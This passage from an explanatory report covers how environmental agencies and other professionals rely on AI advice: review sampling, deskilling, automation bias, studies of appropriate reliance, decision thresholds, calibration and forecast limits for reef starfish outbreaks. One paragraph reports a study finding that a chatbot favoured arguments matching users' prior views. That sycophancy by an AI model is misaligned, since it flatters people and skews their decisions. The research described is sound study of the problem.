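The agency could then search all 200 drafts for the same fault. But when errors share a cause, the officer may miss them all for the same reason. If the AI left the same frog out of ten drafts and the officer doesn't know about the frog, reviewing all ten makes the officer no more likely to notice than reviewing one.

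#### Reviewing by risk

An agency that does not have 1,600 hours for review could fully review only the riskiest drafts. Suppose it picks 40 drafts that contain seven of the ten errors, reviews those fully and skims the other 160. Its reviewers would spend 360 hours and catch about seven errors on average. If the agency had picked the 40 at random, they would contain about two of the errors, and reviewers would catch only three or four of the ten in the same time.

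The benefit therefore depends on how the agency sorts the drafts. It should not rely only on the AI that wrote them, because a draft that overlooks a threatened species will look low-risk. Facts from outside the draft, such as how much land the project would clear and whether the damage could be repaired, are safer. A lack of species records should raise the risk rating. In Australia, where a third of threatened species have never been monitored, treating "no records" as "no risk" would send some of the most doubtful projects to the 15-minute pile.

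The agency should fully review a random sample of the low-risk drafts to test the sorting. If three errors remain among the 160 drafts, a random 20 will contain none of them about two times in three. The agency would therefore have to combine several years of samples before concluding that the pile was safe.

The agency can measure its reviewers more directly by planting errors. Airport security systems do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A manager could insert a known mistake into each of 20 drafts, count how many the officers find, and correct the rest before anyone relies on the drafts. If the officers found only four, the agency would know that they were skimming the drafts more than reviewing them. Green asks for this kind of evidence that oversight works.

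### When reviewers forget how to assess

Even the full review assumes an officer who can catch 90% of serious errors, and Possingham's point implies that this ability comes from doing assessments. If AI writes all the drafts, officers will stop getting that practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Automation leaves people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, but it takes away the everyday work that keeps them skilled enough to do so. She noted that the first generation of monitors may do well because they learned the job before automation.

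An environmental agency could quickly lose the assessors who have written assessments themselves, without anyone deciding that it should. If 10% of its assessors leave each year and their replacements only review AI drafts, the share who have ever written an assessment after n years is 0.9^n. After seven years it is 48%, and the share who could still write one would be lower if the experienced assessors' skills had faded.

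Experienced people can also get worse at a task after they start using AI to help with it. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% in the months afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. Finding a growth on a screen is also quite unlike assessing a proposed mine.

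The obvious remedy is practice. US aviation regulators encourage airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, so that they can still do it when the autopilot fails. An environmental agency could have its officers write 20 of the 200 assessments without seeing the AI's draft. On the earlier numbers, this would reduce the yearly saving from 6,400 hours to 5,760.

The benefits would make up for some of that time. The agency could compare each officer's assessment with the AI's draft for the same project, and every important difference would reveal a mistake by one or the other. New recruits would learn by doing assessments, preferably alongside someone who had done them for years. This will be much harder to arrange once an agency's experienced assessors have retired.

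## Over-trust and under-trust in machine advice

An assessor who stays in practice can still show automation bias and follow a bad forecast despite the evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice because it came from a machine, even when the machine has the better record.

Automation bias can make people act when they shouldn't or fail to act when they should. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes studies of aviation and monitoring in which people acted on wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems that the systems hadn't flagged. At the invented reef agency, an officer might follow the model and send the vessel to a reef where last week's survey found no starfish. Another might ignore a dive operator's report of starfish because the model gave that reef a low score.

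Algorithm aversion often begins with a visible mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people turned against algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms did better than humans overall. An officer who wastes one trip on a model's advice might go back to choosing reefs by instinct and waste more trips as a result.

People can also follow advice when it suits what they already think and ignore it when it doesn't. Researchers call this selective adherence, and it can be hard to prove. Canada's government followed its scientists' cod estimates when they were high, but not when they fell in 1989. This looks like selective adherence, but the minister may have believed the new estimate and deliberately chosen to protect jobs.

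### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following machine advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires both the share of right advice a person accepts and the share of wrong advice they reject. Overall accuracy can hide the difference between these two shares.

Suppose officials A and B each predict which of 100 reefs will have an outbreak. For each reef, they write down an answer, see the model's answer and then give a final one. Each official agrees with the model on 60 reefs and keeps that answer, which is right for 50 of them. Each disagrees with the model on the other 40. Every answer is yes or no, so either the model or the official must be right each time. The model is right on 20 of these reefs and the official on the other 20.

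| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 20 | 18 (90%) | 8 (40%) |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 8 (40%) | 18 (90%) |
| Right final answers, out of 100 | 76 | 76 |

Each official would have got 70 right by either always or never following the model, so both gain something from the advice. But A accepts too much of it and B too little. A course that made officials more suspicious of the model would probably help A and harm B, and an agency that recorded only their scores of 76 would not know which official to send.

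The table uses measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

relative AI reliance = right advice accepted / right advice received after a wrong first answer

relative self-reliance = wrong advice rejected / wrong advice received after a right first answer

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, about half of which used these measures. Many of the others counted a wrong final answer as over-trust whenever it matched the machine's. A and B would then be counted as over-trusting on the ten reefs where they and the model were wrong from the start, although the model had not changed their minds. Asking people how much they trust a system can't replace measuring how they rely on it, because they may give a high rating to a system that simply agrees with them.

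### Experiments with officials and caseworkers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more often than the expert. The same was true of the 904 people in the second experiment, but they also showed selective adherence, in that they more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

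Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Shortly before, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had revealed that the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to such biases. Their experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in an expert, so officials who followed bad advice equally from both would have shown no automation bias.

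Some officials catch a machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied US hotline workers who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and the family's records.

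In an experiment reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), people with less information of their own did worse. In the study, 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% of them were right.

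The caseworkers both over-trusted and under-trusted the suggestions. Those working alone answered 49% of questions correctly. With the most accurate suggestions (96–100% correct), accuracy rose to 76%, still at least 20 points below what copying every suggestion would have achieved. On hard questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 22% to 68%, so caseworkers still got almost a third of these questions wrong despite being shown the right answer. On easy questions, an incorrect suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to 30%, although only four easy questions ever came with one.

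The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement with it did not change significantly with its quality. Someone who accepted 70% of suggestions at random would accept 70% of the wrong ones and reject 30% of the right ones.

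With a chatbot, the advice can also depend on the user's prior view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people discussed choices with a chatbot. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's initial leaning, yet on average the conversations made people's choices less polarised. The experiment used standard choice problems from economics and related fields, so it is only weak evidence about officials under political pressure. Still, a reef officer who mentions wanting to send the vessel will probably hear more reasons for sending it.

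### Experiments with doctors

Researchers have tested how doctors respond to machine advice far more often than how environmental officials do. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time.

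The 65% comes from only 48 cases in which the AI contradicted a physician's right answer, and the physician gave up that answer in 17 of them. Such cases were rare because the AI was usually right, so over-trust can look rarer than it is when it is measured as a share of all decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), for example, reports that medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct view for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments with AI advice, or about 7%. The same calculation for Chanda and colleagues' physicians would give 17 of 736 decisions, or about 2%, although they gave up more than a third of the right answers that the AI contradicted. An agency that receives a figure like 7% should ask whether it is a percentage of all decisions or only of those in which the AI contradicted a right answer.

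Time pressure did not change the 7% rate in the tumour study, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

### Few tests with ecologists

Few if any experiments have tested whether ecologists, conservation managers, fisheries advisers or foresters follow correct AI forecasts and reject wrong ones. Conservation scientists have mostly offered warnings based on experience. The Applied Ecologist's *Can AI improve decision-making in applied ecology?* (2026) lists unnoticed errors in predictions among the risks. The University of Cambridge's *To save nature, AI needs our help* compares over-trust in AI to following a satnav that is clearly going the wrong way. allAfrica's *AI in Nature Conservation* (2026) points out that an ecologist in the field might learn from local people that farms are about to expand, which an AI system would miss if nobody had digitised the information.

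In the closest experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues built a system that passed wildlife photographs to a person when the AI was likely to be unreliable. People did better when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its answer. A reef agency could similarly mark a forecast as doubtful and ask an officer to judge the reef before seeing the score. The benefit might not be the same, though, because a forecast is much harder to check than the identity of an animal in a photograph.

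Weather forecasters have worked with computer forecasts for decades. In 1977 the American meteorologist Leonard Snellman warned that forecasters were handing over too much of their judgement to computers, a problem he called "meteorological cancer". US forecasters have told researchers that their worries about AI include people relying on it beyond the conditions in its training data, rare events, and a lack of hands-on experience, according to slides published by ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre. *AICON* (2026) describes how forecasters have compared a new AI weather model with established models since September 2025. This is a sensible way to learn a model's strengths and weaknesses, but it does not measure how often forecasters wrongly follow the model.

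The finding from medicine and social services that professionals accept some wrong advice and reject some right advice probably applies to ecology too, because it appears in quite different jobs. The percentages will probably differ. Gosciak and colleagues' caseworkers typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question, while a reef officer might have days and could call a colleague. However, a doctor can check advice by examining the patient's skin, while a reef officer cannot yet observe an outbreak forecast for next year. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Ecological forecasts may therefore lead to more over-trust than medical advice does.

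### Why ecologists struggle to learn what to trust

People learn how far to trust an adviser by finding out how often the adviser was right. A weather forecaster can check the advice the next day, but someone who sets a catch limit to rebuild a fish stock may wait ten years for the result, which will also depend on the weather, illegal fishing and later decisions.

Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 60%. An official who sees one result a year has ten after a decade. The worse model has about a one-in-six chance of being right at least eight times out of ten, and the better model has about a one-in-eight chance of being right no more than six times. The official could easily trust the wrong one. A forecaster with a year of daily results would almost never confuse them.

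The outcomes of many conservation decisions are never known, because nobody monitors most reefs or many threatened species. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged whether someone in a picture was over 21, with advice from an AI. Nobody told them the right answers, and as a group they did not learn during the experiment. The experiment had no comparison group that received the answers, so it cannot show how much feedback would have helped.

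The results that do arrive can be misleading. The reef agency sends its vessel to reefs with high scores, so its officers see the false alarms but not the outbreaks on reefs that the model scored low. In Stewart and colleagues' simulation, 62 of the first 100 visits found no outbreak, and an officer might reasonably think the model useless after such a season. With managers' updated model, 85 of the first 100 visits would have found no outbreak, but the officer would never see those results. Surveying a few low-scoring reefs at random would reveal some of the outbreaks the model missed, and testing the old model on the same reefs would give officers a fairer comparison.

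Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. If divers remove the young starfish and no outbreak follows, either the cull worked or the forecast was wrong. An officer who trusts the model will probably credit the cull, and one who distrusts it will say that the outbreak was never coming. Both could repeat this for years without learning whether the forecasts are accurate. Comparing culled reefs with similar unculled ones would help, although managers may be reluctant to leave a threatened reef alone.

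### Remedies that researchers have tested

One popular idea is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Psychologists call steps like this "cognitive forcing" because they make people think before accepting advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-trust more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-trust most, so an agency should not rely on staff satisfaction to choose a design.

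Recording a judgement first can also make people reject good advice. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not the AI was right. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, one of several that *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews, 70 clinicians gave their opinion either before or after seeing the AI's. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinicians did, and 75% without the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers.

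The reef agency should probably still ask its officers for a first judgement. Giving one takes a minute, and the agency could not calculate either measure of appropriate reliance without it. An inquiry could also use it to see whether the officer had doubts before the model's score appeared.

#### Explanations and sources

Explaining a model's advice has done little to correct misplaced trust. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they received advice from a deliberately biased model. When they also saw images showing what had influenced its advice, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. Raees and Papangelis list two common kinds of explanation, based on similar examples and on influential features, as having no effect on whether people rely on advice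 appropriately.

Sources can persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians accepted right advice in 77% of cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they rejected wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases when they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw none. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so some of this difference may come from the questions. A reef officer could be misled in the same way if an AI-written assessment cited a real survey of the wrong reef. Gosciak and colleagues are nevertheless studying whether exact quotations from policy documents would help caseworkers, who could use them to check an answer if they had the time and motivation.

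#### Showing uncertainty

Telling people how sure the machine is has worked better, but not always. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which showing uncertainty helped people identify unreliable advice, made them think more carefully and reduced over-trust. In one of these, a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues with 404 people, participants agreed with a medical search tool less often and gave more accurate answers when it added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

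Based on one experiment, however, Raees and Papangelis include showing uncertainty in their list of methods that had no effect. Gosciak and colleagues write that confidence scores may not improve accuracy if people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Showing uncertainty also requires a real probability, and the starfish forecast's score is not one.

#### Training and experience

People with general training in AI can still be misled by its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had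 put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% and the other group 85%, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Experience in the job helps more clearly, though it doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 80% with correct suggestions to 20% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

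Showing people the machine's mistakes can help some and harm others. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial on 249 people that showed them the AI could be wrong. Participants who overestimated their own ability had been using the AI too little, and the tutorial helped them rely on it more appropriately. But it could make reliance worse among people who underestimated themselves. An agency could therefore use past forecasts with known outcomes to measure how often each official follows wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, then choose practice cases to suit. Officials who trust the model too much would need more cases in which it was wrong, and those who trust it too little would need more in which it was right.

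#### Effort, rewards and accountability

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had apparently extracted from company reports. Requiring some participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions, because agreeing took less work. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who liked it, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors such as age.

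The finding about effort counts against Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's proposal to require officials to justify disagreeing with the AI but not agreeing with it. The participants were online workers, not officials, but busy officials have at least as much reason to avoid extra work.

Making people answerable for their decisions is a more promising remedy. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites an experiment, published in 2000, in which this reduced automation bias. Linda Skitka and colleagues told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer automation errors. Accountability for other things did not have the same effect. If the reef agency judges its officers by how many dispatch orders they process, it should not expect that accountability to make them more careful about the forecasts.

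### The cost of ignoring a good model

Over-trust gets most of the attention, partly because an inquiry can find the machine's mistake, whereas coral lost after officials ignore a good forecast looks like bad luck.

Doctors have also failed to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 along with their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* describes research in which people had less confidence in AI forecasts than in conventional ones. If people ignore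 a storm warning because an AI produced it, they don't benefit from any improvement in its accuracy.

People also make errors of judgement, and these may go uncounted. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies in 2000 and found that statistical predictions about people's health and behaviour were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' judgements. Ecological experts make mistakes too. In southern Australia, eight ornithologists predicted which birds surveyors would find at particular farmland sites. They tended to underestimate small woodland birds such as the superb fairywren, and pooling their predictions reduced the errors but did not remove them. Managers who relied on such predictions might decide that replanting trees was not worth the money, even where the birds had already come back.

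Ignoring a good model wastes money as well as harming wildlife. Suppose each visit by the reef agency's vessel costs A$20,000, and the model does as well as Stewart and colleagues' forecast did in simulation. The first 100 visits would cost A$2 million and find 38 outbreaks, or about A$53,000 for each outbreak. Now suppose a sceptical officer replaces a random half of those reefs with reefs chosen using managers' updated model. The 50 remaining visits would find about 19 outbreaks, and the 50 replacement visits would find seven or eight, at a rate of 15 per 100. The cost per outbreak would rise to about A$75,000, and starfish would go on eating coral on 11 or 12 reefs that the vessel could have treated.

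A good officer would override the model selectively. Overriding helps if the replacement reefs have outbreaks more often than the reefs they replace. An officer with a recent survey could probably choose such reefs, and so might one working in the far north, where the forecast performed much worse. The agency could check whether overrides help by recording each one with its reason and surveying a sample of the rejected reefs. If the rejected reefs had outbreaks more often than the officer's own choices, the officer would have good reason to trust the model more.

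## How to act on a forecast that may be wrong

An officer who knows how far to trust a model still has to decide what to do when it gives a reef a 25% chance of an outbreak. Sending the vessel may be the better choice even though an outbreak is unlikely, depending on what the trip costs, how much an outbreak would destroy and how much of that damage divers could prevent.

### The decision threshold

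Suppose an outbreak has probability p and would cause a loss L. Sending the vessel costs C and prevents a fraction e of the loss, so e is 1 if a cull saves everything and 0 if it saves nothing. If the agency stays away, its expected loss is pL. If it sends the vessel, it pays C and can still expect to lose p(1 − e)L. Sending is better when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C/(eL)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the forecast probability above which the agency can expect acting to cost less than waiting.

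For the invented reef agency, let C be 40 and L be 200, in thousands of Australian dollars. Of the 40, 20 pays for the trip and 20 is the value of the work the vessel could have done elsewhere. If a cull would prevent the whole loss, the threshold is 40/200 = 0.2, so a 25% chance of an outbreak justifies the trip. If it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 40/100 = 0.4, and a 25% chance is too low to justify the trip.

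Agencies can be too optimistic about how well an intervention will work. Babcock, Dambacher and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Different Causes of Crown-of-Thorns Starfish Outbreaks and Appropriate Responses for Management*, report that divers had killed or removed more than 17 million crown-of-thorns starfish from Indo-Pacific reefs since the 1960s. Even sustained culling often failed to prevent serious coral loss.

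The agency can use the threshold to decide whether a single trip is worth making. If several reefs pass it but only one vessel is available, the agency should compare peL − C for each reef. With e at 1 and C at 40, a reef with a 30% chance of an outbreak and a possible loss of 200 gives an expected gain of 20. A reef with a 20% chance and a possible loss of 400 gives 40, so it should come first even though an outbreak there is less likely.

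The officer may also be able to find out more before deciding. Suppose a survey costing 5 would show for certain whether an outbreak is coming. At p = 0.25 and e = 1, sending the vessel immediately has an expected gain of 0.25 × 200 − 40 = 10. Surveying first and sending the vessel only if necessary gives 0.25 × (200 − 40) − 5 = 35. The survey is worth buying at any price below 30. A real survey is worth less than this because divers miss some starfish and the results may come too late.

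### Who decides what a reef is worth

The agency can estimate C from its accounts and e from what happened on reefs where it culled. L is harder to estimate because it includes the coral itself, the income of dive operators and whatever the reef means to its Traditional Owners. An ecologist can estimate how many hectares of coral would die, but no survey can measure how bad that would be. If e is 1, an official who sets L at 400 rather than 100 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.1.

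Choosing L is therefore a value judgement. The accountable official should make it, rather than the model or its developer, because the official has the legal power to do so and can be questioned about it. The official should choose L before seeing the forecast, since anyone who sees the forecast first can pick a value of L that supports the decision they prefer.

A model's cutoff can imply such a judgement even when nobody has made one. Much software labels an event as predicted when its probability passes 0.5. An agency that sends its vessel whenever the label appears is acting as if a trip cost half as much as losing the reef, even if everyone at the agency thinks the reef is worth far more. Stewart and colleagues' cutoff of 0.45 is a reasonable statistical adjustment, but it doesn't account for the cost of a trip.

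Where the statute allows caution, an American agency can put it into L and so avoid the pessimistic estimates that lost the lobster-gear case.

### Calibration

A threshold is useful only if the forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Suppose outbreaks follow only 10% of the forecasts that put the chance at 25%. With e at 1, the officer expects to gain 10 from each trip, but each trip saves only 0.1 × 200 = 20 on average and costs 40, so the agency loses an average of 20 per reef.

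Forecasts that are too low also cause losses. If the model gives some reefs a 15% chance of an outbreak but outbreaks occur on 30% of them, the agency will leave those reefs alone and miss an average gain of 0.3 × 200 − 40 = 20 on each. This loss is harder to notice because it never appears in the accounts.

To check calibration, the agency should group past forecasts with similar probabilities and count how many outbreaks followed. It needs a fair number of forecasts to do this. If one outbreak follows ten forecasts of 25%, the model may be fine, because a calibrated model would do that badly about one time in four. If four outbreaks follow 40 such forecasts, a calibrated model would do that badly less than one time in 50. Outbreaks on neighbouring reefs often occur together, so the agency would need more than 40. Once it knows that "25%" has meant 10%, it can treat such forecasts as 10%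 and keep the vessel for other work, provided that conditions have not changed too much.

The agency needs a model that is well calibrated and also gives higher probabilities to the reefs where outbreaks happen. If 4% of reefs have outbreaks, a model that gives every reef a 4% chance is well calibrated, but the agency can't use it to choose which reefs to visit.

The largest public record of how ecological forecasts perform comes from the NEON forecasting challenge. The Ecological Forecasting Initiative (EFI), a research network, invites anyone to forecast data from the US National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON) before NEON collects them. Software scores the forecasts, and EFI publishes the scores. The challenge now covers ten variables, and EFI (2026) counts more than 93 million pairs of forecasts and observations from 81 sites since 2021.

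*What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* (Olsson, Carey and colleagues, 2025) analysed one year of the challenge's forecasts for seven lakes. Forecasters had to give a range of likely values for each day, up to 30 days ahead. If the ranges are well calibrated, 80% of observations fall inside the 80% range. For water temperature, a model built from boosted decision trees, the same general method as the starfish forecast, came very close, with 80.4% of observations inside its range. The ranges from two forecasts that combined several models were far too wide and contained 91.5% and 96.2% of observations.

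The weaker models more often gave ranges that were too narrow. Many of these models accounted for uncertainty in the weather forecast but not in their own equations or parameters. Such a range can give officials false confidence, so they have reason to ask which uncertainties it includes.

### How far ahead a forecast is useful

A forecast should also do better than a simple guess. Forecasters commonly use two guesses as baselines. One, called persistence, assumes that the latest measurement will stay the same. The other, called climatology, is the average for that time of year. A skill score compares the model's error with the baseline's:

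skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

Zero means no improvement. Zhang and colleagues scored AI-built El Niño models against persistence in this way, for forecasts up to 12 months ahead.

Simple baselines are hard to beat. In Olsson and colleagues' analysis, only 10 of 29 water-temperature models and 6 of 15 oxygen models did better than the average for the day of the year. All three machine-learning models for temperature beat that average, but a model based on lake physics performed best overall. The successful temperature models generally lost their advantage when forecasting 15 to 25 days ahead, although the boosted-tree model kept a small lead for the full 30 days.

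Results were similar for forests. *Predicting spring phenology in deciduous broadleaf forests* describes a round of the challenge in which 18 models, including two baselines, forecast how green eight forests would be each day in spring. Song, Bhat and colleagues (2024), one of the competing teams, reported in *NEON phenology forecasting community challenge* that historical averages for each day were difficult to beat.

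A model that predicts worse than a baseline may still include a real cause. *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* lists other possible reasons for the poor result, including poorly estimated parameters, too little data and an influence the modellers left out. A baseline also does well only while the future resembles the past. The lake models improved most on the baseline at two sites in North Dakota where the water in 2023 was much warmer than in earlier years. An agency that expects a record summer should therefore look at how well its model predicted unusual years as well as its average performance.

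Ecologists can also take some encouragement from meteorology. *Forecasting biodiversity in breeding birds using best practices* points out that early weather forecasts were worse than simple baselines too. They improved partly because forecasters published many forecasts and checked them regularly.

The choice of baseline can make a model look better than it is. *OceanTensorCube and ST-MMT* (2026), a study of bleaching in edible seaweed, compared persistence, which assumes the latest value won't change, with climatology, which uses the seasonal average. On nitrogen measurements from 425 Korean monitoring stations, climatology had 26–36% less error than persistence. A model that improved on persistence by 30% might therefore be no better than a seasonal average. *A Sequence-to-Sequence ConvLSTM Approach for Leaf Area Index Forecasting* (2026) reports gains of 30% and 35% over persistence for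 14-day and 30-day forecasts of leaf cover in the south-central United States. These are good results, but leaf cover follows the seasons, so a forester should also ask for a comparison with climatology.

#### Finding the limit

The forecast limit is the point at which a forecast's error becomes larger than its user will accept. *The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find it. The forecaster chooses observations to check against, a measure of error and a tolerance. They then calculate the error at each distance into the future and find where it first exceeds the tolerance. They repeat this from many starting dates and average the results.

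A forecast's limit is how far ahead it can reach before its error exceeds a chosen tolerance. The limit is relative if the tolerance is a baseline's error, and absolute if it is a fixed amount, such as 2°C. Forecasters can also test a model against its own simulations to find its potential limit, which is roughly how far ahead it could forecast if it described the world perfectly.

Wesselkamp and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that forecasts soil conditions. At one French station, the relative limit for temperature was six hours at the surface and about 11 days in the deepest layer they tested. For moisture, it was three days at the surface and about 20 days in the layer below. The limits also depend on the baseline and on the weather data given to the model, so a developer cannot honestly advertise one limit for every use.

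For forest growth, they set the tolerance for error using the productivity classes that foresters use to value timber. With a tolerance of one class, the forecast's useful range for Douglas fir averaged zero years. With a tolerance of two classes, the range extended to the end of the simulation for three of the five tree species. They checked the model against growth curves reconstructed from a single inventory of each stand, so these figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of the model's accuracy. They still show that a forecast's useful range depends on how much error its user can accept.

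On surveyed reefs, a simple ranking by recent starfish density did slightly better than Stewart and colleagues' one-year forecast. If the reef agency uses that ranking as its baseline, the forecast has already reached its relative limit on those reefs.

A forecast must also leave time to act. *Beyond Algorithmic Accuracy*, a review of AI in insect pest management, explains that forecasts are more valuable when they warn of pests before they reach damaging numbers. If the reef agency needs two months to prepare a vessel, a forecast that is reliable for only 30 days will not help it choose a reef.

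### When models disagree

The reef agency's sample record listed six AI-built models that fitted the data almost equally well, four of which forecast an outbreak on Reef 14. All six came from the same search and data, so they may share a mistake, and the four-to-two split does not imply a four-in-six chance of an outbreak. Olsson and colleagues make a similar point about the lake challenge, where several physics-based models used much the same equations and weather data. Combined forecasts have won other forecasting contests, but in the lake challenge they did worse than some of the models that went into them, so combining models does not guarantee a better forecast.

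The agency should compare models with substantially different structures to see whether they lead to different actions. Suppose one model gives a 30% chance of an outbreak and another gives 60%. If the agency's threshold for acting is 20%, it would act on either forecast. If the threshold is 40%, it would act only on the second, so a survey may be worth its cost.

#### Rival causes of starfish outbreaks

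Disagreement between models matters more when they imply different policies. One explanation of starfish outbreaks is that nutrients washed off farmland feed the algae that starfish larvae eat, which suggests changing how people farm. Another is that fishing removes the animals that eat starfish, which suggests closing reefs to fishing.

Babcock and colleagues compared these explanations using diagrams in which each arrow shows only whether one group increases or reduces another. They traced every path by which a lasting increase in nutrients or fishing would affect the starfish and the coral. If all the paths to a group changed it in the same direction, the prediction was certain. If the paths conflicted, the researchers used the balance of positive and negative paths to estimate how likely an increase was, and treated anything below 80% as uncertain.

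In the simplest diagrams, more nutrients and more fishing each led to more starfish and less coral. The results became less clear as the researchers added detail. Nutrients may also feed the larvae of small invertebrates that eat young starfish, which could cancel out the benefit to the starfish. Catching large fish may allow smaller fish to multiply, and some of those may eat young starfish too. The researchers could not rule out either cause and thought both might operate at once.

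They therefore recommended reducing nutrient run-off and limiting fishing, either through no-fishing zones or overall. One reason to limit fishing is that an earlier study of the Great Barrier Reef found outbreaks more than three times as likely on fished reefs as on reefs closed for at least five years. Closed reefs may differ from fished ones in other ways, and nobody has established which predators matter most. But closures also seem to work faster than land-use changes, so they are a sensible precaution.

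The diagrams show directions and not amounts, so comparing policies takes numbers. The following figures, for hectares of coral saved, are invented.

| Policy | If run-off causes outbreaks | If fishing causes outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on reducing run-off | 100 | 10 |
| Spend everything on restricting fishing | 10 | 100 |
| Divide the money | 70 | 70 |

Splitting the money is never the best policy if the cause is known, but it does tolerably well whichever cause is the real one. An official who was more than two-thirds sure that run-off was the cause would save more coral on average by spending everything on run-off, but would risk saving only 10 hectares if run-off was not the cause. How much of that risk to take is another value judgement for the official.

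Monitoring could eventually tell the causes apart. Babcock and colleagues recommend comparing reefs with different levels of nutrients, fishing and connection to other reefs. If run-off is the main cause, outbreaks should be more common on nutrient-rich reefs whether or not people fish there; if fishing is, they should be more common on fished reefs even in clear water. The agency would also have to count the predators and young starfish, which routine surveys have often left out.

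### Testing a rule before using it

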